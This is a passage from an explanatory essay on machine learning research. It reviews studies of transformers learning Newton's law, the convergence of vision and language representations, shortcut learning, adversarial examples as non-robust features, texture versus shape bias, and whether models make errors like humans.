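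Liu and colleagues trained transformers on a simpler simulation, with one planet, a sun of fixed mass, and coordinates given as ordinary numbers. They added noise to the past positions during training so that the networks would learn to correct small errors. These transformers predicted orbits better than ones given binned coordinates, but they learned Newton's law only when the researchers limited how many past positions the transformers could use. The researchers checked this with linear probes, which test whether a weighted sum of a network's internal activity matches a given quantity. The table gives the share of variation that the probes recovered.

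| Past positions visible | Gravitational force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

Both solutions fit the orbits, so the data left the choice open and the architecture settled it. Elementary mechanics explains why two positions lead to forces. For short time steps,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

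To predict a planet's next position, a transformer that is given only the last two positions needs the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. With 100 positions, it can fit an ellipse and continue the curve. The transformers that fitted ellipses also made smaller errors, because their method is less sensitive to noise. Someone who selected models only for accuracy would therefore have chosen the ones that fitted ellipses, which is Kepler's solution, over the ones that used Newton's.

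This result answers Vafa and colleagues only in part. An ordinary transformer can represent the right law, but Liu and colleagues had to supply a fact about mechanics, that two positions are enough. Linear probes show that the force can be read off the network's activity, but not that the network would use it in a new task. The inductive bias probe measures this, and Liu and colleagues did not apply it to their transformers. They speculate that only a force-based model would work in situations strictly outside its training data.

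### Do different networks converge?

Researchers can check a network against Newton's law because they know the law. Nobody has a comparable formula for the world that photographs and prose describe, so the evidence there is less direct. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argued that networks trained on different kinds of data are coming to represent things in the same way, and that they do so because all their data come from one world. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Images and text are the shadows, and a network that learns to predict enough of them would have to model the objects. (The natural abstraction hypothesis makes a related claim about concepts, that many kinds of mind would arrive at the same ones.)

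A network's representation of an input is the list of numbers that the input produces at some layer inside it. The numbers from two networks are not directly comparable, but the researchers can compare which inputs each network places close together. They take a set of photos with captions, feed the photos to a vision network and the captions to a language model, and find each item's *k* nearest neighbours in both. The score is

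number of neighbours in common / *k*

averaged over all items. A score of 1 means that the two networks agree on every neighbour.

Huh and colleagues found that among 78 vision networks, those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations. On captioned photos from Wikipedia, language models that were better at predicting text also had representations more similar to those of vision networks, even though most of the vision networks had learned from images alone. They suggest this happens because few representations are good enough for many tasks, so training on more tasks leaves networks less room to differ.

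The scores were low. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the measurement for one vision network and one language model, using the original 1,024 photos and ten neighbours. They got 0.135, which means the two networks shared, on average, between one and two neighbours out of ten. Chance would give about 0.01.

Other ways of scoring similarity can exaggerate it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some common measures rise with the size of the networks even when there is nothing to find. Longer lists of numbers produce more similarity by chance. Deeper networks also have more layers to compare, and researchers usually report the best match. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the photos, and recomputed the score many times.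 Only similarity above the level that 95 per cent of the shuffled scores stay below counts as real:

corrected score = (observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

The correction turns a raw score of 0.4 with a threshold of 0.3, for example, into 0.14. After this correction, measures that compare the overall layout of the items no longer rose systematically with model size. For one such measure, the correlation with the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For a measure based on shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which things are close to each other, but not on how far apart they are.

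Koepke and colleagues dispute even this narrower version. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 photos are about 1 per cent of the collection, and in a collection that small the nearest match for a car may be any other vehicle. In a collection of millions, the vision network's nearest match can be a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same model of car. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the score for ten neighbours dropped from 0.135 to 0.008. That is still far above chance, but pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62 after the same enlargement. When the neighbourhood always covered 1 per cent of the items, the agreement between vision and language held steady as the collection grew. The two kinds of network agree on broad categories but arrange the details within them differently.

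Short captions explain some of the difference, since they leave out much of what a photo shows. Longer captions raised the agreement, but the gains stopped at 100 to 250 words, when agreement was still well below that between two vision networks. Stronger language models have not kept closing the gap either. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models, and when they ranked them by reasoning and general knowledge, the recent ones did not follow the trend that Huh and colleagues had reported. When they ranked them by older tests of language prediction, the trend partly continued.

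*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming", but finds no consensus among researchers on what the networks converge to.

### One world or one internet

Even the agreement on broad categories has at least two possible causes. One is that cars and dogs really differ, so any good model of the world should separate them. Another is that people chose what to photograph, wrote the captions and put both online. Koepke and colleagues think the broad agreement is to be expected from overlapping internet data. If they are right, convergence is better evidence that network priors resemble human intuitions than that they fit the world, because the networks would be converging on human categories whether or not those are the best ones.

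Some of Huh and colleagues' findings also suggest that shared data explains part of the agreement between networks. CLIP models, which learned from images paired with human captions, agreed with language models more than the other vision networks did, and their agreement fell after fine-tuning on a classification task. But Huh and colleagues cite evidence that networks represent images similarly to the brain. Brains do not learn to see from the internet, so this similarity is harder to attribute to shared data, though one of the cited studies found that training data strongly affect how closely networks match the brain.

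The training method is a third possible cause. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that the training procedure and the objective determine which similarities appear reliably between independently trained models. In one simple kind of network, the procedure alone determines whether distances agree between training runs. Networks with similar untrained priors could also agree because of those priors, even if they are all wrong.

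The best way to separate these explanations would be to compare networks trained on data that no person had selected or described. If those networks converged as closely as networks trained on captions and photos, shared human data could not explain the convergence. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) looks for convergence in models that predict the results of actions, which earlier work had largely not studied. Such data can come from robots or simulators, although people still design the robots and choose the tasks. For now, the convergence results are weak evidence that networks capture the world rather than the human record of it.

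### Where people are wrong

Language models learn from text, so the process that generates their data is people writing. When many people believe something false, what they write doesn't match the world. A model that predicts their mistake has still predicted the process correctly.

In 2021, researchers at Oxford and OpenAI published TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions designed to draw out false answers that models learn from human text. In an example from *DISCO* (2025), models asked which company makes the objectively best razor often answer "Gillette", probably because of advertising slogans in their training data, though no razor is objectively the best. The largest models in the original tests were generally the least truthful, because getting better at predicting human text had also made them better at predicting human errors.

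A model that gives a wrong answer may still have learned the right one. Internet text contains both the myth that ostriches bury their heads in sand and many corrections of it, and a good predictor has to learn when each is likely to appear. Further training can then teach the model to give the correction. Models of GPT-4's generation had such training, but *The Polite Liar* (2025) reports that they still gave confident wrong answers to a substantial share of the questions.

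A high score on TruthfulQA is no longer good evidence that one of the newest models has stopped repeating misconceptions. The questions and answers have been public for five years, so models may have seen them in training. Some recent uses of the test are also very limited. *TriEval* (2026) gave three open models only the first 60 questions, in multiple-choice form. The wording of the answers can also reveal which ones are true. The true answer to a question about a myth is often a denial, so a model could score well just by choosing sentences with "no" or "not" in them. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) tries to remove such cues by rewriting the answers, with instructions that false answers contain exactly two negations and one hedge but still assert the myth.

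### Forecasting

Questions about the future avoid the problem of leaked answers, because no text contains the answer when the model makes its forecast. They also directly test how well the model fits the world, since its forecasts can later be compared with what happened.

The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares AI forecasters (bots) with professional human forecasters on the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question in the summer of 2026. This is a statistical tie, because if the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94 per cent of the time. The professionals had led by 11.3 points in the third quarter of 2024 and by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025, but by only 1.25 points in spring 2026.

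The best bots tied with the professionals only as a team. Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points. Most of those bots are evidently much worse than the best ten, so using a language model does not guarantee good forecasts.

ForecastBench, a separate test, gave a similar result. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares models with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. This comparison is less direct than the one on Metaculus because the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and the newer models answered later questions.

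These results are better evidence for the fit claim than the convergence studies, because a model cannot match professionals on future events by reciting its training text. But forecasting bots can read current news, including other people's predictions, and a system that combined those predictions skilfully could do well without much understanding of its own. The bots are also more than bare language models. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the leading forecasters are usually specialised systems built by start-ups, with general-purpose models about six months behind. Since the scores measure only accuracy, a tie with professionals is no evidence that the bots share human priors.

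Alexander considers it an open question how far this success extends to less conventional questions, such as conditional forecasts of how a party's election win would change the chance of a stock market crash. Bots could answer many ordinary questions, such as whether the party will win, by continuing past trends, much as Kepler's ellipses continue an orbit. To answer conditional questions, they need to know how one event affects another. Most of the conditions also never come true, so there are fewer outcomes to check the answers against.

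## Shortcut learning

Forecasting by continuing a trend fails when the trend breaks. Image classifiers have a similar weakness, which researchers have studied in much more detail. A shortcut is a pattern that predicts well in training but that the designers did not intend the network to use, like the snow under the huskies. Some shortcuts show that a network's prior fails to fit the world. Others show only that it differs from the human prior, although people often cite shortcuts in general as proof that networks have bad priors.

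### How the easiest cue wins

A photo usually contains several cues to its label. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly et al., 2020) gives the example of telling white swans from bears. Colour works for almost all photos but fails for polar bears. Shape works for polar bears too, but it is a more complex cue. To find out which cues networks learn, Shah and colleagues built artificial datasets with cues of precisely defined complexity.

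In one dataset, each example consisted of 50 numbers, any one of which was enough to tell two classes apart. One number was a simple cue, for which a single threshold separated the classes. The other 49 were complex cues, whose values fell into five bands that alternated between the classes, so a learner needed four thresholds. After training, the researchers shuffled some of the numbers between examples to see which ones the network relied on. Shuffling the simple cue reduced the network's accuracy to chance, but shuffling all the complex cues changed neither its accuracy nor its confidence, even when there were 249 of them. Yet networks trained without the simple cue learned the complex ones and reached 100 per cent accuracy.

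Shah and colleagues proved a version of this result for a small network trained on data with one simple and one complex cue. Training changes a network's weights in response to its errors. The weight on the simple cue grows within a few steps until the network classifies nearly every example correctly. By then, the weight on the complex cue is still close to its random starting value, and few errors remain to change it.

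A network's prior can outweigh the data, so that it relies on a simple cue even when complex cues are more accurate. In another dataset, the simple cue was uninformative for 10 per cent of the examples, so a network that used it alone could get at most about 95 per cent right. Every complex cue was perfectly predictive. The networks still relied only on the simple cue and scored about 95 per cent on new examples. They scored between 98 and almost 100 per cent on the training examples, presumably because they had memorised many of those for which the simple cue was uninformative.

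The researchers also made pictures that joined a handwritten digit to a photo, with a zero for every car and a one for every truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although a network trained on the photos alone got about 95 per cent right. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that such evidence relies on partly artificial data because nobody has a general and rigorous definition of a "feature". Cues in natural photos are harder to separate, and the effect may be less extreme there.

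### Networks that tie in testing

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found a related problem in ordinary systems. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but may behave differently elsewhere. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet, which contains more than a million labelled photos. The copies differed only in the random seed, which determines the starting weights, among other things.

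The copies averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy on held-out photos, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of those photos, average accuracy fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photos did not predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones. For 113 kinds of object, two copies disagreed, on average, on about a quarter of the ordinary photos and about half of a set showing the same kinds of object in unusual settings.

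D'Amour and colleagues found the same thing in a system for detecting eye disease. Two copies that differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning gave almost equally reliable probabilities for images from the four camera types used in training, but their reliability clearly differed for images from a fifth type.

Shah and colleagues' networks all relied on the same cue, whereas these copies relied on different ones. The results are compatible if simplicity bias determines which cue a network uses when one is much easier than the rest, and chance determines it when the cues are similarly difficult.

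Underspecification does not explain every shortcut, because the training data sometimes favours one. One skin cancer classifier relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had marked the lesions they judged to be cancerous. Their judgement may have drawn on information missing from the photo, and in that case the most accurate model for such data has to use the ink. In Bayesian terms, the likelihood favours the shortcut, and a better prior would have to outweigh it. But the classifier is meant to help doctors reach a diagnosis, so it has to work before they mark the skin.

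### When a shortcut counts against fit

A network that classifies images by a background or an ink mark fails when conditions change and that cue no longer predicts the label. If the new conditions occur in the real world, as huskies on grass and unmarked skin do, the failure counts against the claim that network priors fit the world. It often also counts against the claim that they resemble human intuitions, since few people would have learned the same rule.

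Other cues still predict correctly in new cases, but people cannot see them or would never think to use them. A network that relies on such a cue may fit the world very well, so its behaviour is evidence only against the claim that network priors resemble human intuitions. The imaginary network that recognised poisonous mushrooms by their gills was an example. The best candidates for real cues of this kind come from research on adversarial examples, which are images with small, deliberate changes that make a network mislabel them. The changes are usually so slight that a person would miss them or take them for noise.

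### Learning from features that people cannot see

Many researchers had treated adversarial examples as faults in the networks. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that networks are vulnerable because they respond to real patterns that people do not perceive. They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image *x* into a number. If there are two classes, labelled *y* = 1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful when

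average of y · f(x) > 0

so that it tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. It is robust if it stays useful after an adversary has made the most damaging small change δ to every image:

average of the lowest possible y · f(x + δ) > 0

A non-robust feature predicts the label in ordinary images, but an adversary can reverse it with a change that people would overlook.

To test whether such features are useful, the researchers built a dataset in which only those features could teach a network the correct labels. They started with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes, and a network trained on it in the usual way. For each photo, they picked a target class and changed the pixels slightly so that the network would assign the photo to that class. For example, they altered a photo of a dog until the network classified it as a cat, then saved it with the label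 "cat". A person still sees a dog, so the whole dataset looks mislabelled. They then trained a new network on this dataset from scratch and tested it on ordinary photos with correct labels.

They made one version with target classes chosen at random and another with a fixed rule that, for example, labeled every dog a "cat". They did the same with a subset of ImageNet. The table gives the new networks' accuracy on ordinary photos.

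| Training data | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photos, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photos, random target classes | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photos, target classes set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10 per cent on CIFAR-10. The version with the fixed rule is the harder test because everything a person can see in the training photos points to the wrong class. A network that learned only from those visible features would label every dog in the test set a cat and score close to zero.

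In a companion experiment, the researchers made images that kept mainly the features used by a network that resists adversarial changes. Ordinary training on these images produced a new network that was accurate and fairly resistant. Vulnerability to adversarial changes therefore depends on the features in the data as well as on the training method.

Ilyas and colleagues conclude that a tail or an ear is no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature. They argue that the changes that fool a classifier are small only by a human standard of similarity, and that making models robust and interpretable will require building human priors into training. This is a strong argument against the claim that neural network priors resemble human intuitions, but it barely weakens the claim that they fit the world.

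### The published replies

*A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) introduces six comments on the paper, which the online journal *Distill* published in August 2019 with its authors' responses. Two of the commentators, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, had been sceptical but reproduced the main result with their own code.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested a less surprising explanation. Pushing a photo towards "cat" might add a faint trace of robust features, and the new network might learn from those. Goh trained a simple classifier that could use only robust features. On the data with random targets it reached 23.5 per cent, well above guessing, so robust features explain part of that result. On the data with the fixed rule it reached 6.8 per cent, below guessing. The 43.7 per cent in the original experiment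 therefore still needs another explanation, and non-robust features are a plausible one.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful features. Nakkiran searched for changes that would fool one network while ten others still recognised the photo. In one set of tests, the altered photos fooled their target 99.3 per cent of the time but fooled a newly trained network only 1.7 per cent of the time, compared with 82.5 per cent for ordinary adversarial examples. A network trained on Nakkiran's examples classified only 2.8 per cent of ordinary photos correctly.

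Ilyas and colleagues answered that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. They said the result supports their explanation of why the same example often fools many networks, since networks trained on the examples that did not transfer learned nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) draws the same distinction between examples that exploit non-robust features and "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of one particular set of weights.

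Nakkiran's figures also show that networks don't always prefer the hidden features. When Nakkiran repeated the fixed-rule experiment with ordinary adversarial examples, the new network followed the hidden features for 33.2 per cent of the test photos and the visible content for 27.3 per cent. With a different limit on the size of the changes, the figures were 23.7 per cent for the hidden features and 40.4 per cent for the visible content. So networks use both, and the balance depends on the details of the attack.

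In another comment, Eric Wallace showed that a network can also learn to classify ordinary photos from another network's training mistakes, or from that network's labels for images of unrelated things. A trained network's labels can apparently pass on its knowledge in several ways, not only through invisible changes to pixels.

The experiments don't show whether the hidden features hold in the world or only in one collection of photos. The test photos came from the same collection as the training photos, so a quirk in how they were gathered or processed would also count as a useful feature. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) favours a more natural explanation, that many non-robust features are entangled with things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if non-robust features were as useful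 as ordinary ones, networks should be able to learn good representations from them alone, and it concludes that they are not real features. If the hidden features are mostly quirks of the collection, they are evidence against the claim that network priors fit the world, as the surgical ink is.

### Are people completely blind to them?

The contrast with people is less absolute than it first seemed. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reported that people could often anticipate which label a machine would give to such an image. Many of the images in that study were not subtle, though, and some looked like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that the agreement was weak and came partly from educated guesses based on features such as colour. With better controls, the agreement fell almost to chance.

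In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) altered images with changes small enough to pass for noise. In one experiment, participants saw two versions of the same photo, for example of an omelette. The researchers had altered one version to make networks more likely to answer "cat" and the other to make them more likely to answer a different class. Participants had unlimited time to decide which version looked more like a cat. In other rounds they chose which looked more like the other class, so always picking the more distorted picture would not have helped.

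With the smallest changes, which moved each colour value by at most 2 steps on a scale of 256, people chose the version the networks favoured 52 per cent of the time. Chance is 50 per cent, and with nearly 400 participants the difference was statistically reliable. Larger changes produced a larger difference. A network that was not used to create the images made the corresponding choice 85.3 per cent of the time.

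People and networks therefore seem to pick up some of the same faint patterns but give them very different weight. A person almost always judges the photo by the visible omelette, while a network can classify it by the faint pattern. By this measure, networks resemble people only slightly.

### Texture against shape

Finding adversarial examples takes a computer search, but networks and people can also disagree about cues that anyone can see. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) compared how networks and people use texture and shape. (CNNs, or convolutional neural networks, such as ResNet-50, apply the same small filters all over an image.) The researchers used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 images with conflicting cues, such as a cat's outline with an elephant's skin.

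People and networks sorted these images into 16 categories. Participants were told that there was no right or wrong answer, so the experiment directly tests whether the networks' choices resemble human ones. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9 per cent of the time and ResNet-50 22.1 per cent. Three other CNNs chose it between 17 and 43 per cent of the time.

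A network that relies on texture to classify photos like those in ImageNet is using a cue that predicts the label well. Geirhos and colleagues tested a network that could only combine evidence from patches of 9 by 9 pixels, which are too small to show the shape of most objects. The correct label was still among its top five guesses for 70 per cent of the photos.

The researchers then repainted ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these images chose the shape 81 per cent of the time. It was somewhat less accurate on ordinary photos than one trained on the original images, but more accurate on almost every kind of distortion tested. Texture is a less reliable cue in distorted images, more like the snow and the ink. Relying on it can therefore be evidence of a poor fit to the world when images are distorted,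 but only of a difference from human intuitions when they are not.

### Objections to the texture result

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) raises three objections to the design. The "texture" in the images often included colours and pieces of outline from the other object. It also covered the background, so it took up more area than the shape. Finally, participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

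Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time, instead of setting cues against each other, and measured how much accuracy remained. They smoothed away texture with a filter that preserves edges, and disrupted shape by cutting photos into squares and shuffling them. Nine large squares break up an object's overall outline, and 36 small ones also break up its parts. Twenty people and a range of networks classified the altered photos. The table gives the remaining accuracy as a share of accuracy on the original photos.

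| | Texture smoothed | 9 squares shuffled | 36 squares shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 94% | 62% |
| CLIP | 95% | 96% | 76% |

ResNet-50 did well when smoothing reduced texture and badly when the squares were shuffled, the opposite of what we would expect from a network that relied mainly on texture. Burgert and colleagues conclude that it depends most on local shape, such as the outlines of parts. It still differed greatly from people, who kept 76 per cent of their accuracy on the most shuffled photos. The smoothing left some texture behind, and shuffling adds artificial edges that may themselves confuse networks. A ResNet-50 had also classified most of the photos with great confidence, so harder photos might give different results.

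Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that many of the original images are hard even for people to interpret. When participants named the texture, their agreement was 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.73 for shape. People may therefore seem to prefer shape partly because they could not identify some of the textures. The usual score also does not measure how well a network uses either cue. A network that recognises 8 per cent of shapes and 2 per cent of textures scores the same as one that recognises 80 and 20 per cent.

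Kim and colleagues made new images that show only a shape or only a texture, and checked that people could recognise both. They scored each network by how high it ranked the correct label among all its options. ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.77 on the original images and 0.49 on this test, where 0.5 means no preference.

These two studies undermine the popular claim that CNNs recognize objects by texture and ignore shape. They are weaker evidence about the prior, because both measure what a network can do when one cue is missing, while the prior affects which cue it uses when both are present. Only the cue-conflict design tests this, and its images are flawed. The safest conclusion is that older CNNs used shape, but relied on more local and fragile shape cues than people do.

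### Newer models

Recent models look more like people on these tests. In Burgert and colleagues' comparison, CLIP came closest to the human figures. Kim and colleagues found a clear preference for shape in every version they tested of DINOv2 and of OpenCLIP, an open model of the same type as CLIP. Language cannot be the only cause, since DINOv2 learned from images without captions. Language does seem to help, though. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that standard vision models mostly followed texture when it conflicted with shape, while models trained with guidance from language shifted markedly towards shape. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) reports that models trained to generate images also favour shape much more than traditional CNNs do, but that the results vary widely by kind of object.

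In chatbots that accept images, the preference for shape or texture also depends on the prompt. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) found that such models tended towards shape by default, and that prompts stressing texture or shape could shift their answers with little effect on accuracy. The models had information about texture all along, and the wording changed how much they used it. The models tested, such as LLaVA-NeXT-7B, are small and weak by late-2026 standards, so the paper's figures may not hold for current ones. A model with a human-like preference for shape may also still misclassify different photos than people do.

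### What more varied data change

Varied data help by making some cues fit the labels worse than others. In the repainted version of ImageNet, a rule based on texture no longer fits the labels, so it has a lower likelihood and the prior matters less. The same principle explains why a network's reliance on a cue depends on the kind of image it is trained on. Burgert and colleagues found that the same architecture relied most on shape when trained on everyday photos, more on colour when trained on medical images and more on texture when trained on aerial and satellite images.

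How data is presented to a learner can also matter. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports that training modelled on how human sight develops leads networks to rely on shape and handle distortion better.

Using a bigger network and more training data helps a lot but doesn't remove the problem. D'Amour and colleagues also tested a larger network that was first trained on 300 million photos. It got 55.5 per cent of the pixelated images right, compared with 19.7 per cent for ResNet-50, and was twice as accurate on objects in unusual settings. But accuracy still varied far more on some distorted images than on ordinary ones between copies that differed only in the random choices made for fine-tuning.

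To break a tie deliberately, designers have to know which cues are competing. Once someone has noticed the snow, it is easy to add photos of huskies on grass. Breaking the tie is harder when the competing patterns are goals, a problem researchers call goal misgeneralization, or when people cannot see the cue at all. Adversarial training can deal with cues that people cannot see. It searches for the small change to each training image that most damages the network's answer, then trains the network on the changed image with its correct label. Ilyas and colleagues describe this as imposing a prior, because it discourages the use of features that an adversary could reverse. It can also reduce accuracy, since some of those features are useful.

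Adversarial training does not make networks rely on the same cues as people, however. In Shah and colleagues' artificial datasets, it made networks combine several simple cues where these were available, but they still did not use the complex ones. Kim and colleagues found that 12 adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 used neither shape nor texture more than the ordinary version did.

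## Whether vision models and people make the same mistakes

The experiments on texture and shape tested one pair of cues at a time. Researchers can also check whether networks and people get the same pictures wrong, which doesn't require deciding in advance which cues matter.

### Why errors reveal more than accuracy

Suppose a network and a person each name 80 out of 100 photos correctly. If they failed on the same 20, that would suggest the same things are hard for both. But they may have failed on completely different photos, which would suggest that they recognise objects in different ways. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these cases. We can also learn more about the prior from the errors than from the correct answers, because the errors come mostly from blurred or badly lit photos, which leave several answers open.

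Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure called error consistency, which adapts a statistic from the social sciences. It starts from how often two observers are both right or both wrong about the same picture, and corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the observers have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated,

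expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

If two observers are each right on 80 per cent of pictures and their errors are independent, they should both be right on 64 per cent and both wrong on 4 per cent, so they would agree on 68 per cent by chance. If they agree on 74 per cent, κ is the excess over chance divided by the largest possible excess, 0.06 / 0.32, or about 0.19. Out of 100 pictures, they would both fail on seven instead of the four expected by chance. A κ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same pictures, and a negative κ means they share fewer errors than expected by chance.

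Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, proved that when two observers are equally accurate, κ can be interpreted as the share of answers that one copies from the other, with the rest given independently. A κ of 0.19 is therefore equivalent to copying about one answer in five.

κ is harder to interpret when the person and the model differ in accuracy. If a person is right on 75 per cent of the pictures and a model on 95 per cent, they can agree on at most 80 per cent, and they would agree on 72.5 per cent by chance. κ therefore cannot exceed 0.27, even if the person fails on every picture the model gets wrong. A model that never makes a mistake has a κ of 0 with any observer who sometimes does. A low κ can mean that a model is more accurate than people or that it sees differently. Klein and colleagues recommend using pictures that people get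 wrong about half the time, because κ then equals the share of copied answers whatever the model's accuracy.

Even a high κ would not prove that two observers work the same way. Two sorting programs can use different methods and always produce the same list. A low κ may come from differences in what the observers learned from as well as in their untrained priors, because the networks in these studies mostly learned from labelled photos and the people from a lifetime of seeing.

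### The human ceiling

Two people do not make exactly the same mistakes, so a κ of 1 is too strict a standard for a model. The fair standard is the human ceiling, which is the agreement between two people on the same pictures.

Geirhos and colleagues compared networks with ten people who saw each picture for a fifth of a second and then chose one of 16 categories. On the pictures with conflicting shape and texture, κ averaged 0.331 between two people and 0.068 between a person and ResNet-50. It was 0.080 between a person and AlexNet, a network from 2012, and 0.066 between a person and CORnet-S, whose design imitates the brain's visual system. Between CORnet-S and ResNet-50, κ was 0.711. These two networks made largely the same mistakes as each other but different mistakes from people, perhaps partly because both had learned from ImageNet.

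Networks that rely on texture are bound to disagree with people on pictures where texture and shape conflict. But κ was also close to zero on line drawings, which have no texture. More accurate networks agreed more with people on silhouettes but less on ordinary photos.

Klein and colleagues reanalysed a later comparison of 52 networks with people. The gap between people and networks held up, but many of the reported differences between networks did not. When the networks were ranked by their agreement with people, each one's margin of error overlapped with its neighbours'. Even with 400 pictures, the 95 per cent confidence interval for κ is about 0.2 wide, so they recommend using at least 1,000 pictures. They also note that people tend to be closer in accuracy to each other than to the networks, which by itself makes a higher κ between people more likely.

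### Distortions on a scale of human difficulty

Studies of errors need difficult pictures, which researchers usually make by distorting ordinary ones. The settings for different distortions are not comparable, since nobody can say how much blur equals a given loss of contrast. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, solved this by measuring each distortion by how much harder it made the task for people:

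score = (mean on distorted pictures − mean on clear pictures) / standard deviation on clear pictures

The means are averages of people's accuracy, converted to log-odds (the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). Suppose people are typically right on 95 per cent of clear pictures and 75 per cent of blurred ones, which gives log-odds of 2.94 and 1.10. If the standard deviation on clear pictures is 0.5, the blur has a score of −3.7. A loss of contrast with the same score counts as equally difficult.

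Xu and colleagues scored 65 combinations of distortion type and strength from an existing dataset. The scores fell into four groups: little or no distortion, mild distortion, strong distortion, and distortion so extreme that people could only guess. They left the extreme group out when ranking the models because people's errors in that group had no common pattern for a model to share.

They used κ and a second measure, how often two observers who are both wrong give the same wrong answer. They averaged the two and divided by the same average for pairs of people, so a model at the human ceiling would score 1.

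Vision-language models, which learn from images together with text, were the most consistently close to people. The ones tested were versions of CLIP and a similar model called BLIP. Under mild distortion, convolutional networks were closer to people than vision transformers, which apply the architecture of language models to patches of an image. Under strong distortion, vision transformers were about as close to people as the vision-language models, and convolutional networks fell behind both. With strong blur or noise, the κ between convolutional networks and people was almost zero. No model came near the human ceiling at either level of distortion.

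Higher accuracy again did not go with more human-like errors. The transformers were typically more accurate than the convolutional networks on clear pictures, but their errors under mild distortion were less like people's.

The human results help explain why difficulty matters so much. Under mild distortion, people tended to fail on the same pictures and often gave the same wrong answer, as if the distorted picture looked like a particular other object. Under strong distortion, their errors varied more from person to person. This lowers the human ceiling for strongly distorted pictures, so a model needs less agreement with people to reach a given share of it. Only four people saw each distortion, so the ceilings are rough estimates. Xu and colleagues leave open whether the model families differ because of their architecture or their training.

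### Which way the confusions run

κ takes no account of which wrong answer an observer gives. People judge a robin to be more like a bird than a bird is like a robin, and mistakes can be lopsided in the same way. An observer might often call a cat a dog but rarely call a dog a cat.

Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026), in *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, looked for such directional confusions in about 83,000 human responses and in the responses of several networks to the same kinds of picture. The pictures came from 16 categories and had 12 types of distortion. For each of the 120 possible pairs of categories, the researchers calculated a difference such as

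| share of cats called "dog" − share of dogs called "cat" |

They then counted how many pairs showed any difference and averaged the size of the difference over those pairs. The last two rows of the table are for networks trained on distorted pictures to improve the networks' robustness.

| | Pairs with a directional confusion | Average difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| People | 71% | 4.2 |
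| All networks together | 54% | 14.1 |
| Networks trained on one distortion | 50% | 3.0 |
| Networks trained on a mixture of noise | 58% | 2.5 |

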